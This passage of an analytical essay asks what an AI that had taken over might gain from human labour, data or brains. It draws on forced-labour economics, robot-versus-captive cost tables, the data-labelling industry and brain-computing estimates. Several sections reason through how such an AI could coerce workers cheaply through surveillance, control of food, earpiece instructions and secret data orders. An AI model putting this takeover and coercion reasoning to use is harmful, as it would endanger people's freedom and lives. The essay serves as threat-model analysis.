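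Unlike the Russian landowners, a single AI that controlled all the farmland would have no competitors for workers. It could offer people just enough food to live on in return for work, and leave them free to refuse, though they would starve if they did. It might then need hardly any guards except to protect the food. Several AIs that competed for workers would be more like the Russian landowners, and would gain more from an agreement to stop people moving.

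Domar also worked out when an owner would profit from replacing a slave with a free worker. The owner would do so only if

output of free worker − output of slave > wage of free worker − upkeep of slave

Suppose a free worker produces $30 a day and earns $20, while a slave produces $22 and costs $10 to keep. The free worker produces $8 more but costs $10 more, so the owner keeps the slave. If the slave produced only $15, the owner would do better with the free worker. Technical progress may increase the differences in both output and cost, so Domar saw no guarantee that it would end slavery. The cotton gin, for example, made slavery much more profitable.

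Domar thought population growth was more certain to end forced labour. As workers become more plentiful, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave, and owning people becomes pointless. Robots could also make labour plentiful, but the consequences would be worse. The landowners Domar describes still want the work of the people they free, whereas an indifferent AI with enough cheap robots would have no reason to own people or hire them.

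### Work that is easy to watch

Whether a slave produces $22 or $15 depends partly on the work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that close supervision and pain suit work that mostly needs effort, while ordinary rewards suit work that mostly needs care. An overseer can easily see whether somebody is carrying ore, but can less easily tell whether somebody is pruning a vine well. Fear also affects how well people work. Fenoaltea cites psychological research suggesting that anger makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones.

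The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, used both forced and free labour. The forced workers carried and ground ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Plantation owners went further and reorganised the work to suit forced labour. According to the National Humanities Center, they divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise closely, and field hands worked in lockstep under a man with a whip.

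Masters who couldn't watch their slaves closely tended to rely on rewards. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and Information*, uses this to explain why masters freed slaves. In some occupations the slave knew much more than the master about how well the work was going, so the master had to offer a reward to get it done properly, and the largest one he could offer was freedom.

A resentful worker can also do more damage in some places than in others. Fenoaltea estimates that in the American South in 1860, the property that careless or malicious slaves could harm was worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements that one slave tended cost about five times as much as he did. Even divided among the worker and four dependents, that would be about the price of a working slave per person. Fenoaltea thinks the greater need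 for careful work helps explain why closely supervised gangs were less efficient on Roman plantations than on American ones.

An AI's power stations and chip factories would be more like the vineyard than the cotton field, because they contain expensive equipment that workers could easily damage. An AI could use cameras to follow every movement of a man threading a cable through a robot's joint, and then test the joint. It would have more trouble telling whether a technician who failed to find a fault had really looked for it. Surveillance would therefore let an AI force people to do more kinds of work than a human overseer could, but it would not necessarily make frightened people good at careful work.

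### How much force an employer uses

Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat force as something an employer buys, like any other input. In their model, an employer has one worker and one project. If the project succeeds, it produces goods worth a certain amount, and if it fails, it produces nothing. The game has three steps:

1. The employer chooses a quantity of "guns", *g*. Guns stand for anything that makes it costly to refuse the job, including guards and confiscated identity papers. The employer also offers a wage or a punishment for success, and another for failure.
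2. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she escapes, but the employer hurts her first. She ends up with *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is her outside option, meaning how well off she would be elsewhere.
3. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, *a*, is the probability that the project succeeds, and more effort costs her more. The employer sees the result but not the effort.

The employer does best by paying her after a success and punishing her after a failure. Guns save him money because someone with more to fear from refusing will accept worse terms. For a given level of effort, each extra unit of guns lets him cut the reward for success by one unit. If the worker succeeds half the time, this saves him half a unit on average, and if she succeeds nine times in ten, it saves him 0.9. He buys guns until the cost of one more unit equals this saving:

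*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*

*χ*′(*g*) is how fast the cost of guns rises as the employer buys more, and *η* measures how expensive force is in general, which can depend on the law, for example. Since *a* is on the right-hand side, an employer who wants more effort also uses more force.

In the model, an employer whose product is more valuable wants more effort and uses more force to get it, so a captive would be better off with an unproductive master than with a productive one. Workers also put in more effort when force costs the employer less, but they always lose more than the employer gains. Output can be high even when coercion leaves the two sides worse off in total, so the high output of slaves in the American South is not enough to show that slavery was efficient, although some historians have taken it as evidence.

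Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that people with worse alternatives work harder and face more force. A worker who has somewhere better to go is expensive to push hard, so the employer settles for less effort and pays the reward less often. The employer therefore gains less from using force to cut the reward.

This helps explain why scarce labour sometimes led to serfdom and sometimes weakened it. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages force, as Domar expected. But it can also improve workers' alternatives, which discourages force. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. In western Europe after the Black Death, the second may have been larger. In eastern Europe, where western demand kept grain prices high and workers had few strong towns to escape to, serfdom grew harsher.

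Employers may also have to pay for guards and prisons before they know how many workers they will catch. In that case, scarce labour makes force less attractive, because employers may catch fewer workers and waste more of that spending. This would matter less to an AI that already had cameras and armed robots for other purposes.

### If the master were an AI

An AI could greatly reduce *η*, the cost of force. Human masters need human guards, who have to be fed and may sympathise with the prisoners. An AI could use copies of itself, which never sleep and are hard to bribe. In the model, when force costs less, masters use more of it and workers put in more effort.

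Control of food and power would also leave people with poor alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for runaways who fall into the hands of another coercive employer. If *γ* is the chance of this happening, *G* is the average quantity of guns and *w* is what a worker could earn in freedom, the outside option is

*ū* = *w* − *γG* / (1 − *γ*)

The worker's expected loss is *G* when the chance of recapture is 50 per cent, nine times *G* at 90 per cent, and 99 times *G* at 99 per cent. The formula is undefined at 100 per cent, when nobody escapes, but an AI with complete control might come close to that. If a takeover killed many people, the survivors would be scarce, but they would not have the vacant farms that helped English peasants. Their situation would be closer to that of the eastern European serfs, at least until there were enough robots.

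Captives could still make force less worthwhile for the AI. In the model, workers who become more useful to their employer suffer more coercion, so they have reason to avoid learning skills that help him, and even to sabotage his equipment. They would rather learn skills that would help them elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why forced labour is rare in jobs that require specialised skills, as an alternative to Fenoaltea's more psychological explanation. An AI could get round part of the problem by telling workers what to do through an earpiece, so that they never had to learn the job.

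Several of the model's assumptions might not hold for an AI. One is that the employer can't see how hard people work, and much of the analysis depends on it. If he could dictate effort, the amount of force he used would no longer depend on workers' alternatives or on prices. By the same algebra, each unit of guns would save him a full unit of pay instead of a fraction of one, so he would use more guns as long as he was still paying any wages. He might rarely have to punish anyone, because people who knew he could see everything would do as he demanded.

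The model also assumes that an employer whose worker leaves gets nothing, which would no longer be true once a robot could do the job. Cheap robots would lower the price of whatever the workers produce, and in the model, employers use less force when that price is lower. The workers might still not benefit, because the price could fall so low that the AI no longer had a use for them.

The model also allows a wage of zero and leaves out the expense of feeding and housing workers. Its employer loses nothing by punishing a worker, whereas an AI that depended on a few hundred technicians would lose some labour each time it injured one. Human masters could replace people more easily when there was a slave trade, but an AI might have to raise replacements from birth and feed them for years before they could do anything useful.

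Some of the model's assumptions may fit an AI better than they fit human employers. The workers own nothing, so the employer cannot fine them, and only he has the land or machinery that makes their work valuable. Both would probably be true after an AI takeover. Another assumption is that the law allows coercion. Human slaveholders needed the state for that, but an AI in control could make the law itself.

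### A captive and a robot by the hour

These models compare forced labour with paid labour, but an AI would also compare it with machines. A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how close the costs of forced labour and machines could be.

Suppose it costs $10 a day to feed, house and guard a captive who works 12 hours a day. Each hour of work then costs $0.83. A $20,000 robot that lasts three years and works 20 hours a day provides 21,900 hours of work, at $0.91 an hour before power and repairs. If the two work equally well, the captive is 8 cents an hour cheaper. The two cost the same if the robot's price falls to $18,250, and at $10,000 the robot costs $0.46 an hour.

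In the replacement test, the value of the captive's work, *v*, can be no higher than the robot's hourly cost. The $0.83 stands for *a*, as long as the resources used to keep the captive would not be worth more elsewhere.

The captive's advantage of 8 cents could easily disappear. Suppose a captive needs six months' training, during which upkeep costs $1,825, and then works for three years. Training adds 14 cents to each hour of work, making the robot cheaper. Training the first robot may also be expensive, but the AI can copy the result to every other robot of the same kind.

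Sabotage could cost even more, because a robot costs as much as 2,000 days of a captive's upkeep. If each captive destroyed one robot every 1,000 days, the losses would add $20 a day per captive and bring the total cost of an hour's work to $2.50. Captive labour would stay cheaper than the $20,000 robot only if each captive wrecked no more than one robot in about 57 years of work.

| Source of labour | Cost per hour |
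|---|---|
| Captive at $10 a day | $0.83 |
| Captive, with six months' training before three years' work | $0.97 |
| Captive who wrecks a $20,000 robot every 1,000 days | $2.50 |
| $20,000 robot | $0.91 |
| $10,000 robot | $0.46 |
| $100,000 robot | $4.57 |
| $1 million robot | $45.66 |

The robot figures all assume three years of work at 20 hours a day and leave out the cost of power and repairs. Current robots fall far short of that workload. The million-dollar prototype that Lee described would need constant battery changes and a lot of spare equipment to work 20 hours a day, so $45.66 an hour is probably far too low.

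The $100,000 robot that Davidson and Hadshar imagined would cost about $2.28 for each hour of human work it replaced if it worked twice as fast as a person. That is still more than the $0.83 an hour that a captive would cost. The robot's price doesn't matter for jobs that robots can't yet do.

Robots could undercut paid workers long before they undercut captives. An American labourer who earns $40,000 for 2,000 hours costs $20 an hour. On the same assumptions as before, a robot working at human speed would be cheaper than this labourer if it cost less than $438,000, but cheaper than the captive only if it cost less than $18,250. Between those prices, an AI that cared only about cost would choose captives over both robots and American workers, if it could prevent sabotage. Wages in much of the world are far lower than $20 an hour, and an AI that controlled the food supply could lower them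 further. Forced labour would then save it less, because it could hire people for little more than their upkeep.

This price range matters most if robots stay in it for a long time. The price of a robot that starts at $100,000 must halve between two and three times before the robot is cheaper than the captive. That might take only a few years if robots build robots as quickly as Davidson and Hadshar expect, but it could take decades by Lee's much slower estimates.

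*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) says slavery would probably be a poor way for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to get work out of people. Van Belle says robots are much cheaper and more reliable for physical work, and that an ASI wouldn't need anyone's forced mental work. If it did want something from people, he thinks it would have subtler methods, such as "happy pills", manipulation and brainwashing. He gives no figures and doesn't say how the ASI would get its robots.

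The economic evidence supports him once robots can do the work for less than a person's upkeep. Even before then, it supports him for jobs that need care or specialised knowledge, or that give people the chance to damage expensive equipment. He is probably wrong about simple, easily watched work while robots are expensive or clumsy and people have nowhere to go. His own alternatives might not do much better at careful work. Workers given drugs to keep them happy might need fewer guards, but an AI would still have to trust them not to make mistakes in a chip factory.

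## People as sources of data

An AI could get human data without capturing anyone, because companies already run a large industry that collects it. They pay people to label pictures, compare answers, write out how experts solve problems and film their own hands at work. Although the buyers are mostly AI developers and robot makers, and the workers can usually quit, the industry is the best evidence about what human data costs, how much of it machines need, and how the people who supply it fare.

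### How people supply training data

Driving software learns to recognise pedestrians from pictures in which people have marked them, usually by drawing a box around each one. Labelling has since spread to grimmer material. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a system that can learn to write autopsy reports only after people have sorted and annotated its training material.

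Chatbots also need people to rank their answers. A worker reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give every reply a score. If *d* is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one a person prefers, and a reply that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88 per cent. The chatbot practises on new questions and learns to write replies that score highly, so one human judgement can influence many replies that no person reads. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for their 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters preferred the resulting model to one with over a hundred times as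 many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

More recently, developers have been paying professionals to define good work in their own fields. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer who lost her work to ChatGPT. Under the pseudonym Katya, she describes joining Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people there were inventing questions a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis, and the checklists are an attempt to create one.

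Robots need first-person video of hands at work, which few people had recorded before. In Chennai, a 25-year-old housewife straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for the data company Objectways. An app alerts her if her hands leave the frame. The Straits Times' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* also describes a studio where an engineering graduate records about 90 four-minute videos a day, six hours in total, many of which show her folding a towel. After several thousand hours of filming, the studio changes the wallpaper to vary the footage for clients.

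Buyers care about the details of the setting. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that Objectways pays Americans to film their own housework because a robot that had learned to grip Indian steel plates might smash American ceramic ones.

### Pay and conditions

In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri described people doing online tasks that customers assumed software was doing. In 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. The same year, Wired reported that Finnish prisoners were earning €1.54 an hour answering questions about construction documents. The prisoners had volunteered, and the start-up collecting the answers had struggled to find Finnish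 speakers who would do the work cheaply.

Sama, the firm that employed the Kenyans, later supplied workers to Meta. In April 2026 it announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 of them after Meta ended the contract. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman who had worked at Sama for over a decade. Meta's software had tracked everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks.

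Better-paid workers also have little control. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that an AI conducts their first interview and software tracks their hours. When one academic tried to amend her contract, an AI assistant called Melvin replied that she could accept it as written or decline it. Katya's first project disappeared a few days after she joined. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people went over it, while the number of workers on the project tripled.

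Workers often don't know who they work for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people selling selfies, footage of their homes and photographs of their identity documents to buyers they can't identify. Some African workers unknowingly helped a secret American military unit.

Pay varies enormously. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates, which perhaps few people get. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, relies on Mercor's own figures for its average. The American median comes from a survey of 160 data workers in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America. The union wants to organise these workers, and dissatisfied workers may be more likely to answer its survey. For home filming, Humanoid.guide's *Gig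 Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* describes a start-up with contractors in several countries. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) converts the Chennai housewife's 250 rupees an hour into dollars.

| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers training models | Up to $400 an hour, advertised | PYMNTS |
| Mercor's experts | $111 an hour on average | Dagens PS |
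| American data workers | $15 an hour (median) | Communications Workers of America |
| Filming chores for the start-up Micro1 | About $15 an hour | Humanoid.guide |
| Filming chores in Chennai | Just over $2 an hour of video | Geo News |
| Small online tasks in Brazil | Under $2 an hour on average | Dias |
| Night shifts at Sama in Nairobi | About $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Packing aprons in Karur while wearing a camera | $90 a month | NPR |

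Hourly rates can overstate earnings. Two-thirds of the American workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when they had no tasks. A researcher has interviewed ten labellers in China and Australia for a study still under way. Mint's *An AI job boom?* reports that most of them did general tasks, which normally paid 6 Australian dollars a day or less.

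The woman packing aprons had worn a camera three times before a journalist told her what it was for. She works from about nine to six, six days a week, and earns roughly 38 cents an hour. The imaginary captive in the earlier calculation would cost 83 cents an hour to feed, house and guard. An AI that could hire people on the same terms as her would save no money by imprisoning them, and it could film them without asking.

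Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these workers. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports thousands of Indian factory workers wearing cameras, while BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, which summarises the BBC, reports hundreds of thousands of Indians paid to record everyday activities.

Some workers see benefits in the work. The housewife in Chennai asked who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh and found that many saw the work as a way to gain prestige and get ahead, despite exploitative and unreliable pay. Conditions also show signs of improving. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, found that some teams had revised pay structures or offered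 annotators mental health support. Kenyan workers have formed a Data Labelers Association, though *AI Is African Intelligence* (Koebler, 2026) still calls them underpaid.

### The claim that people are already tools

Critics of the AI industry argue that people are already being used as tools, before any superintelligence exists. Software interviews workers, times and scores them, and decides whether they get another task. The workers may never learn what their work was for. The same treatment by a misaligned AI would be a standard example of instrumentalisation.

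The critics add that companies, rather than the AI, are using people. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) defines AI as a relationship in which a device seems to take over some human mental labour. Guest compares chatbots to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden in its cabinet. On this view, much of a chatbot's apparent intelligence comes from programmers, poorly paid labellers and people whose writing was taken by companies without permission, and asking what the machine wants from people repeats the mistake of the audience who thought the automaton was playing chess.

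It matters who is using people as tools, because a company can change how it behaves. Margarida Silva, who studied data work for the Dutch research centre SOMO, told Arends that large technology companies create the demand for this work and the conditions it is done in, and could use their power to improve those conditions. A story about a machine that enslaves people leaves these companies out. It may even make them look good by exaggerating what they can build.

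The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to create a superintelligence, and that their belief in one makes them careless about the damage they do while pursuing it. His examples are cyberattacks, and he doesn't mention data workers. But his reasoning also applies to them, since a company that thinks humanity's fate depends on winning a race will probably give little thought to annotators' wages.

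Newport gives little support for his confidence about the future. He writes that the companies are many key innovations away from superintelligence, but doesn't name any. One reader objected that AI was improving too quickly for such confidence, citing rapid progress during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of non-verbal reasoning. Another replied that such tests are self-contained checks of knowledge and don't measure raw intelligence. Progress on a test doesn't show that superintelligence is close, but Newport can't show that it is far away without naming the missing innovations.

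Guest's definition has a different weakness. It counts an abacus or an alarm clock as part of an AI relationship, so it makes human thought part of all AI, whatever the technology does. Readers can't use it to judge whether a future system would need more human input. A chatbot also differs from the chess automaton, which needed a man inside for every game. Most of a chatbot's labellers did their work before the conversation started, and the chatbot would still answer questions if they all resigned.

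The critics are still right about the present, and their complaint doesn't depend on Newport's forecast. Companies can be using people now, and an AI could still use them later. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of the later danger distracts from the present one, using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments didn't measure how governments or charities divide their time and money, where a trade-off seems more likely.

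Secrecy about clients could also let a misaligned AI with some money order recordings through the same chain of contractors, and the people wearing the cameras would notice nothing unusual. Rules requiring buyers to identify themselves would help today's workers and make such orders harder to place.

But calling data workers tools may not help them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found that these workers object to exploitative conditions, not to the work itself. It warns that describing them as "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their efforts to gain recognition.

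### Learning without people

A superintelligence would have little use for model answers from Mercor's lawyers and doctors, because it could write better ones itself. In the board game Go, machines stopped needing human examples in 2017. DeepMind's original AlphaGo was first trained on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

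Go suits this method because the rules determine who has won, but the method works wherever a computer can check the result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that practised on mathematics and coding problems. It was rewarded for correct answers and was given no human solutions at that stage. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. R1-Zero still depended on people, though, because it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

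AI can replace some human judges as well. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a model to be less harmful by having an AI compare answers against a short list of written principles. People wrote the list, but they didn't have to label each harmful answer. Katya's checklists similarly turn her judgement into a standard that software can apply after she has gone.

AI companies still need people. Gray and Suri describe a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which automating one task creates new ones that machines can't yet do. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this. All ten labellers interviewed in China and Australia were getting less work as AI improved, and the remaining work was harder. Meanwhile, Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as many experts as he can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The Information's *Mercor Plans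 Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office.

But the range of work that AI can't yet do without experts is shrinking too. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, the latest version of ChatGPT gives him an answer in half an hour.

### Whether AI needs fresh human writing

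Some people expect that AI will always need human writing because models get worse when they learn from their own output, an effect known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text generated by the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

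A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, estimates the average and the variance (a measure of spread), and draws 100 imaginary heights from that estimate. They then repeat the process using only the imaginary heights. With the usual formula, which divides by the number of heights, the variance shrinks on average by a factor of

1 − 1/100

each time. After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left. Very tall and very short people vanish first, because a small sample often misses them and later rounds have no way of bringing them back.

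Collapse is fairly easy to avoid, however. The language model deteriorated only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding new data to it. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing everything makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 of them. If each generation adds its output to the pile, the error grows by a factor of

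1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. They found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models. Checking synthetic data and throwing out the mistakes can help too.

Model collapse therefore gives an AI a reason to keep its library of human writing, but no reason to keep the writers. A superintelligence could also learn from telescopes, laboratories and its own factories, whose data would not be copies of its earlier output.

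### What only people could supply

Facts about people themselves are harder to replace. An AI could not learn by practising mathematics what a particular woman likes, how her liver handles a new drug, or what she does when frightened. An AI that still had human opponents could use much of this information to persuade or outwit them. After a takeover, an AI indifferent to people would have far less reason to want it, unless its goal involved them.

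Even then, the AI might not need many people. To estimate what share of people prefer one thing to another to within one percentage point, a pollster needs about 9,600 people chosen at random. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point takes about 960,000. Estimating the share to within one point in each of a thousand different groups would take 9.6 million people, or roughly one in 830 of those alive. Studying rare diseases and unusual talents would require larger samples.

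Force might spoil the data. A woman locked in a flat may choose whichever face she thinks her captor wants, and her pulse reflects the effects of captivity. Payment doesn't guarantee honest data either, since Mercor has caught contractors using AI to write critiques they were supposed to write themselves. An AI that wanted to know how free people behave would have to leave some people free, or let them believe they were. It might watch them as a biologist watches wild birds. They would live under observation and for someone else's purposes, but possibly quite comfortably.

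### Keeping the people or the records

An AI needs to record a person's answer only once and can then copy it with almost no resources, whereas the man on the assembly line has to thread a new cable for every robot. A person who supplies data therefore tends to become less useful to the AI over time, because each year she can tell it less that it couldn't have predicted.

Suppose her first year of answers is worth 100 to the AI, each later year is worth 80 per cent of the one before, and the resources used to keep her would yield 10 a year elsewhere. Her eleventh year is worth 10.7 and her twelfth 8.6, so she passes the replacement test for eleven years. After that, her answers are still useful to the AI, but it would gain more by using the resources elsewhere.

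An AI's need for human data would last longer if people kept changing. Slang, fashions and diseases change, so records from 2026 would be a poor guide to people in 2126. But an AI in full control would decide how much people's surroundings changed. It would need new data only if it wanted to know how people were changing, or if they could still do something it had to anticipate.

Records also don't contain answers to questions that nobody asked at the time. A detailed enough brain scan might provide them if the AI could run it as a working simulation, which would give the scans in *AI 2027* a use. Such a simulation is far beyond present science. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone is not enough to simulate a brain.

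An AI that relied on simulated people would also have to check whether they behaved like real ones. It could test them against old records, but those wouldn't show how living people respond to something new. It might keep a few thousand people as a comparison group for that purpose, and it would need them only until it trusted the simulations.

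## Human brains and brain tissue as computing hardware

An AI that couldn't yet simulate a human brain might try to run its own calculations on real ones, whether or not the people involved knew or agreed. Many people associate this idea with *The Matrix* (1999), although the machines in that film use human bodies for power, not human brains for computing.

In Probst's *The Matrix* (1999), an article in *American Cinematographer*, the film's cinematographer, Bill Pope, describes the plot. Humans black out the sun to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines respond by putting people in pods, using them "as batteries" and feeding a simulated world into their brains. In a transcript, Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, the rebel leader Morpheus says that a person generates more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs (British thermal units) of body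 heat.

### Why people can't be batteries

Neither figure shows how much power a person could supply. Volts don't measure energy, and Morpheus doesn't say how long it takes to produce the heat. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of

2,000 × 4,184 joules / 86,400 seconds ≈ 97 watts

Over any long period, no more than that can come out. At 97 watts, it takes about three days to produce 25,000 BTUs.

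The machines would get far less than 97 watts of electricity per person, because most of the energy leaves the body as low-temperature heat. In a room at 20°C, even a perfect engine could turn only about 5 per cent of this heat into electricity, or about 5 watts per person. A power station that burned the same food at 40 per cent efficiency would generate 39 watts without the need for a simulated world.

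Morpheus adds that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. A man's body contains roughly 125,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for about two months, so the population would soon starve without another source of food. He also says that the machines combine human energy with "a form of fusion", but a working fusion reactor would give them the energy they need without any people.

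On the Effective Altruism Forum, Caruso asked how a misaligned AI might use humans for energy within the known laws of physics. One reply suggested that he had confused the plot of *The Matrix* with the argument that an AI would use people's atoms. An AI might burn people for fuel, but it would have no reason to keep them alive as generators.

### The story about the early script

Fans of The Matrix often say that the machines originally used human brains as processors, and that the studio changed this because it thought audiences would be confused. Game Rant reports the studio's involvement as a rumour and says nobody has definitively explained why the plan changed, but it assumes that there was such a plan. Screen Rant says the directors, Lana and Lilly Wachowski, revealed in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", but the quoted words don't describe the idea. The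 quotation may not be genuine, because the Wachowskis wrote an introduction for that DVD set but left the commentaries to philosophers, critics, and members of the cast and crew.

The scripts provide little support for the story. According to *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels*, the final shooting script matches the film almost exactly, apart from some trims and a cut subplot about earlier candidates for the hero's role. An earlier draft could have been different, and one from 1994 exists, but there is no good evidence that any draft used brains as processors.

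A likelier source is *Goliath*, a short story by Neil Gaiman. The blogger JWE says in *Neil Gaiman's “Goliath”* that Gaiman wrote it for the film's website after reading the script. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* quotes the story's narrator, who believes that people are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world. Gaiman may have taken this idea from the script, but he could just as easily have invented it.

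*Goliath* also shows how hard it is to treat a brain like a chip. During an alien attack, the machines speed up the people wired into them by a factor of about 142,000, so that the narrator lives through ten years in 37 minutes. A nerve impulse, which normally lasts about a millisecond, would have to last seven billionths of a second. An engineer can run a chip somewhat faster than its normal speed, but no drug or electrode could make living cells work that quickly.

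### How much computing a brain does

The best argument for using brains is that they seem to get an enormous amount done on about 20 watts. To compare them with computers, one needs an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would have to perform to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made such an estimate for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

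- He estimated how much computation it would take to imitate what neurons and their connections do.
- He took a part of the brain whose job computers can also do, such as processing images, and scaled up from the computation they need.
- He used physics to work out the most that the brain's energy supply could allow.
- He looked at how much information passes between different parts of the brain.

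The first method gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹.

Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Nobody knows how close the brain comes to this limit, and neurons use energy for many things besides computing.

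Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts. It therefore gets 2.25 × 10¹² operations out of each joule. On Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain gets

10¹⁵ / 20 = 5 × 10¹³

operations per joule, which makes it about 22 times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it would be about 2,200 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip would be between four and five times as efficient as the brain. The chip also looks better at lower precision, since it can do about four times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers.

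Human brains also have the advantage of already existing. Restrepo used higher estimates of the brain's computing power, but even on Carlsmith's middle figure, eight billion brains would provide about 8,000 times as much computing as the world's computers. If the supply of chips doubled every year, it would take 13 years to catch up. Until then, an AI that had taken over and knew how to run its own calculations on human brains would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

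### What a brain can't do for anyone else

The comparison is misleading because Carlsmith estimates how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does, not how much computing a brain could do on somebody else's problem. A person might take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, and use 5,800 joules of food energy in that time. The chip does more than two quadrillion simpler multiplications a second. Almost all the brain's activity goes into seeing, moving, remembering and keeping the body alive, and nobody knows how to redirect it to a calculation of their choice.

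A programmer can load new software onto a chip in seconds and copy it to a million others. A brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, which differ from person to person, so an AI could not copy one person's skill into another and would have to teach each person separately. It also could not pause a brain, save its state, or undo a change that failed.

A new brain also takes years to grow. If chips' efficiency doubled every two and a half years, it would rise by a factor of about 150 over 18 years. A brain that was 22 times as efficient as current chips at birth would then be about a seventh as efficient as the chips available when it reached adulthood. Using people who are already alive would avoid this wait, but raising more people for computation would be a poor investment.

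Brains are also slow to give answers. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people process information at around 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memorising. This rate measures how quickly someone's choices reduce uncertainty about a task's outcome. When someone types, only their choice of key counts, because pressing a key a little harder doesn't change the text. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter carries roughly one bit because English is quite predictable.

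At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than nine days to produce a one-megabyte file. All eight billion people together would produce 80 gigabits per second, less than one fast fibre-optic link in a data centre can carry.

Electrodes might avoid some of this by reading neurons directly, since activity inside the brain is far richer than behaviour. But Neuralink's implant has only about 1,000 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain, and adding more might not help much if the slow part is deciding what to do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* reports Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that someone typing through a very advanced Neuralink might eventually communicate about as fast as someone on the phone.

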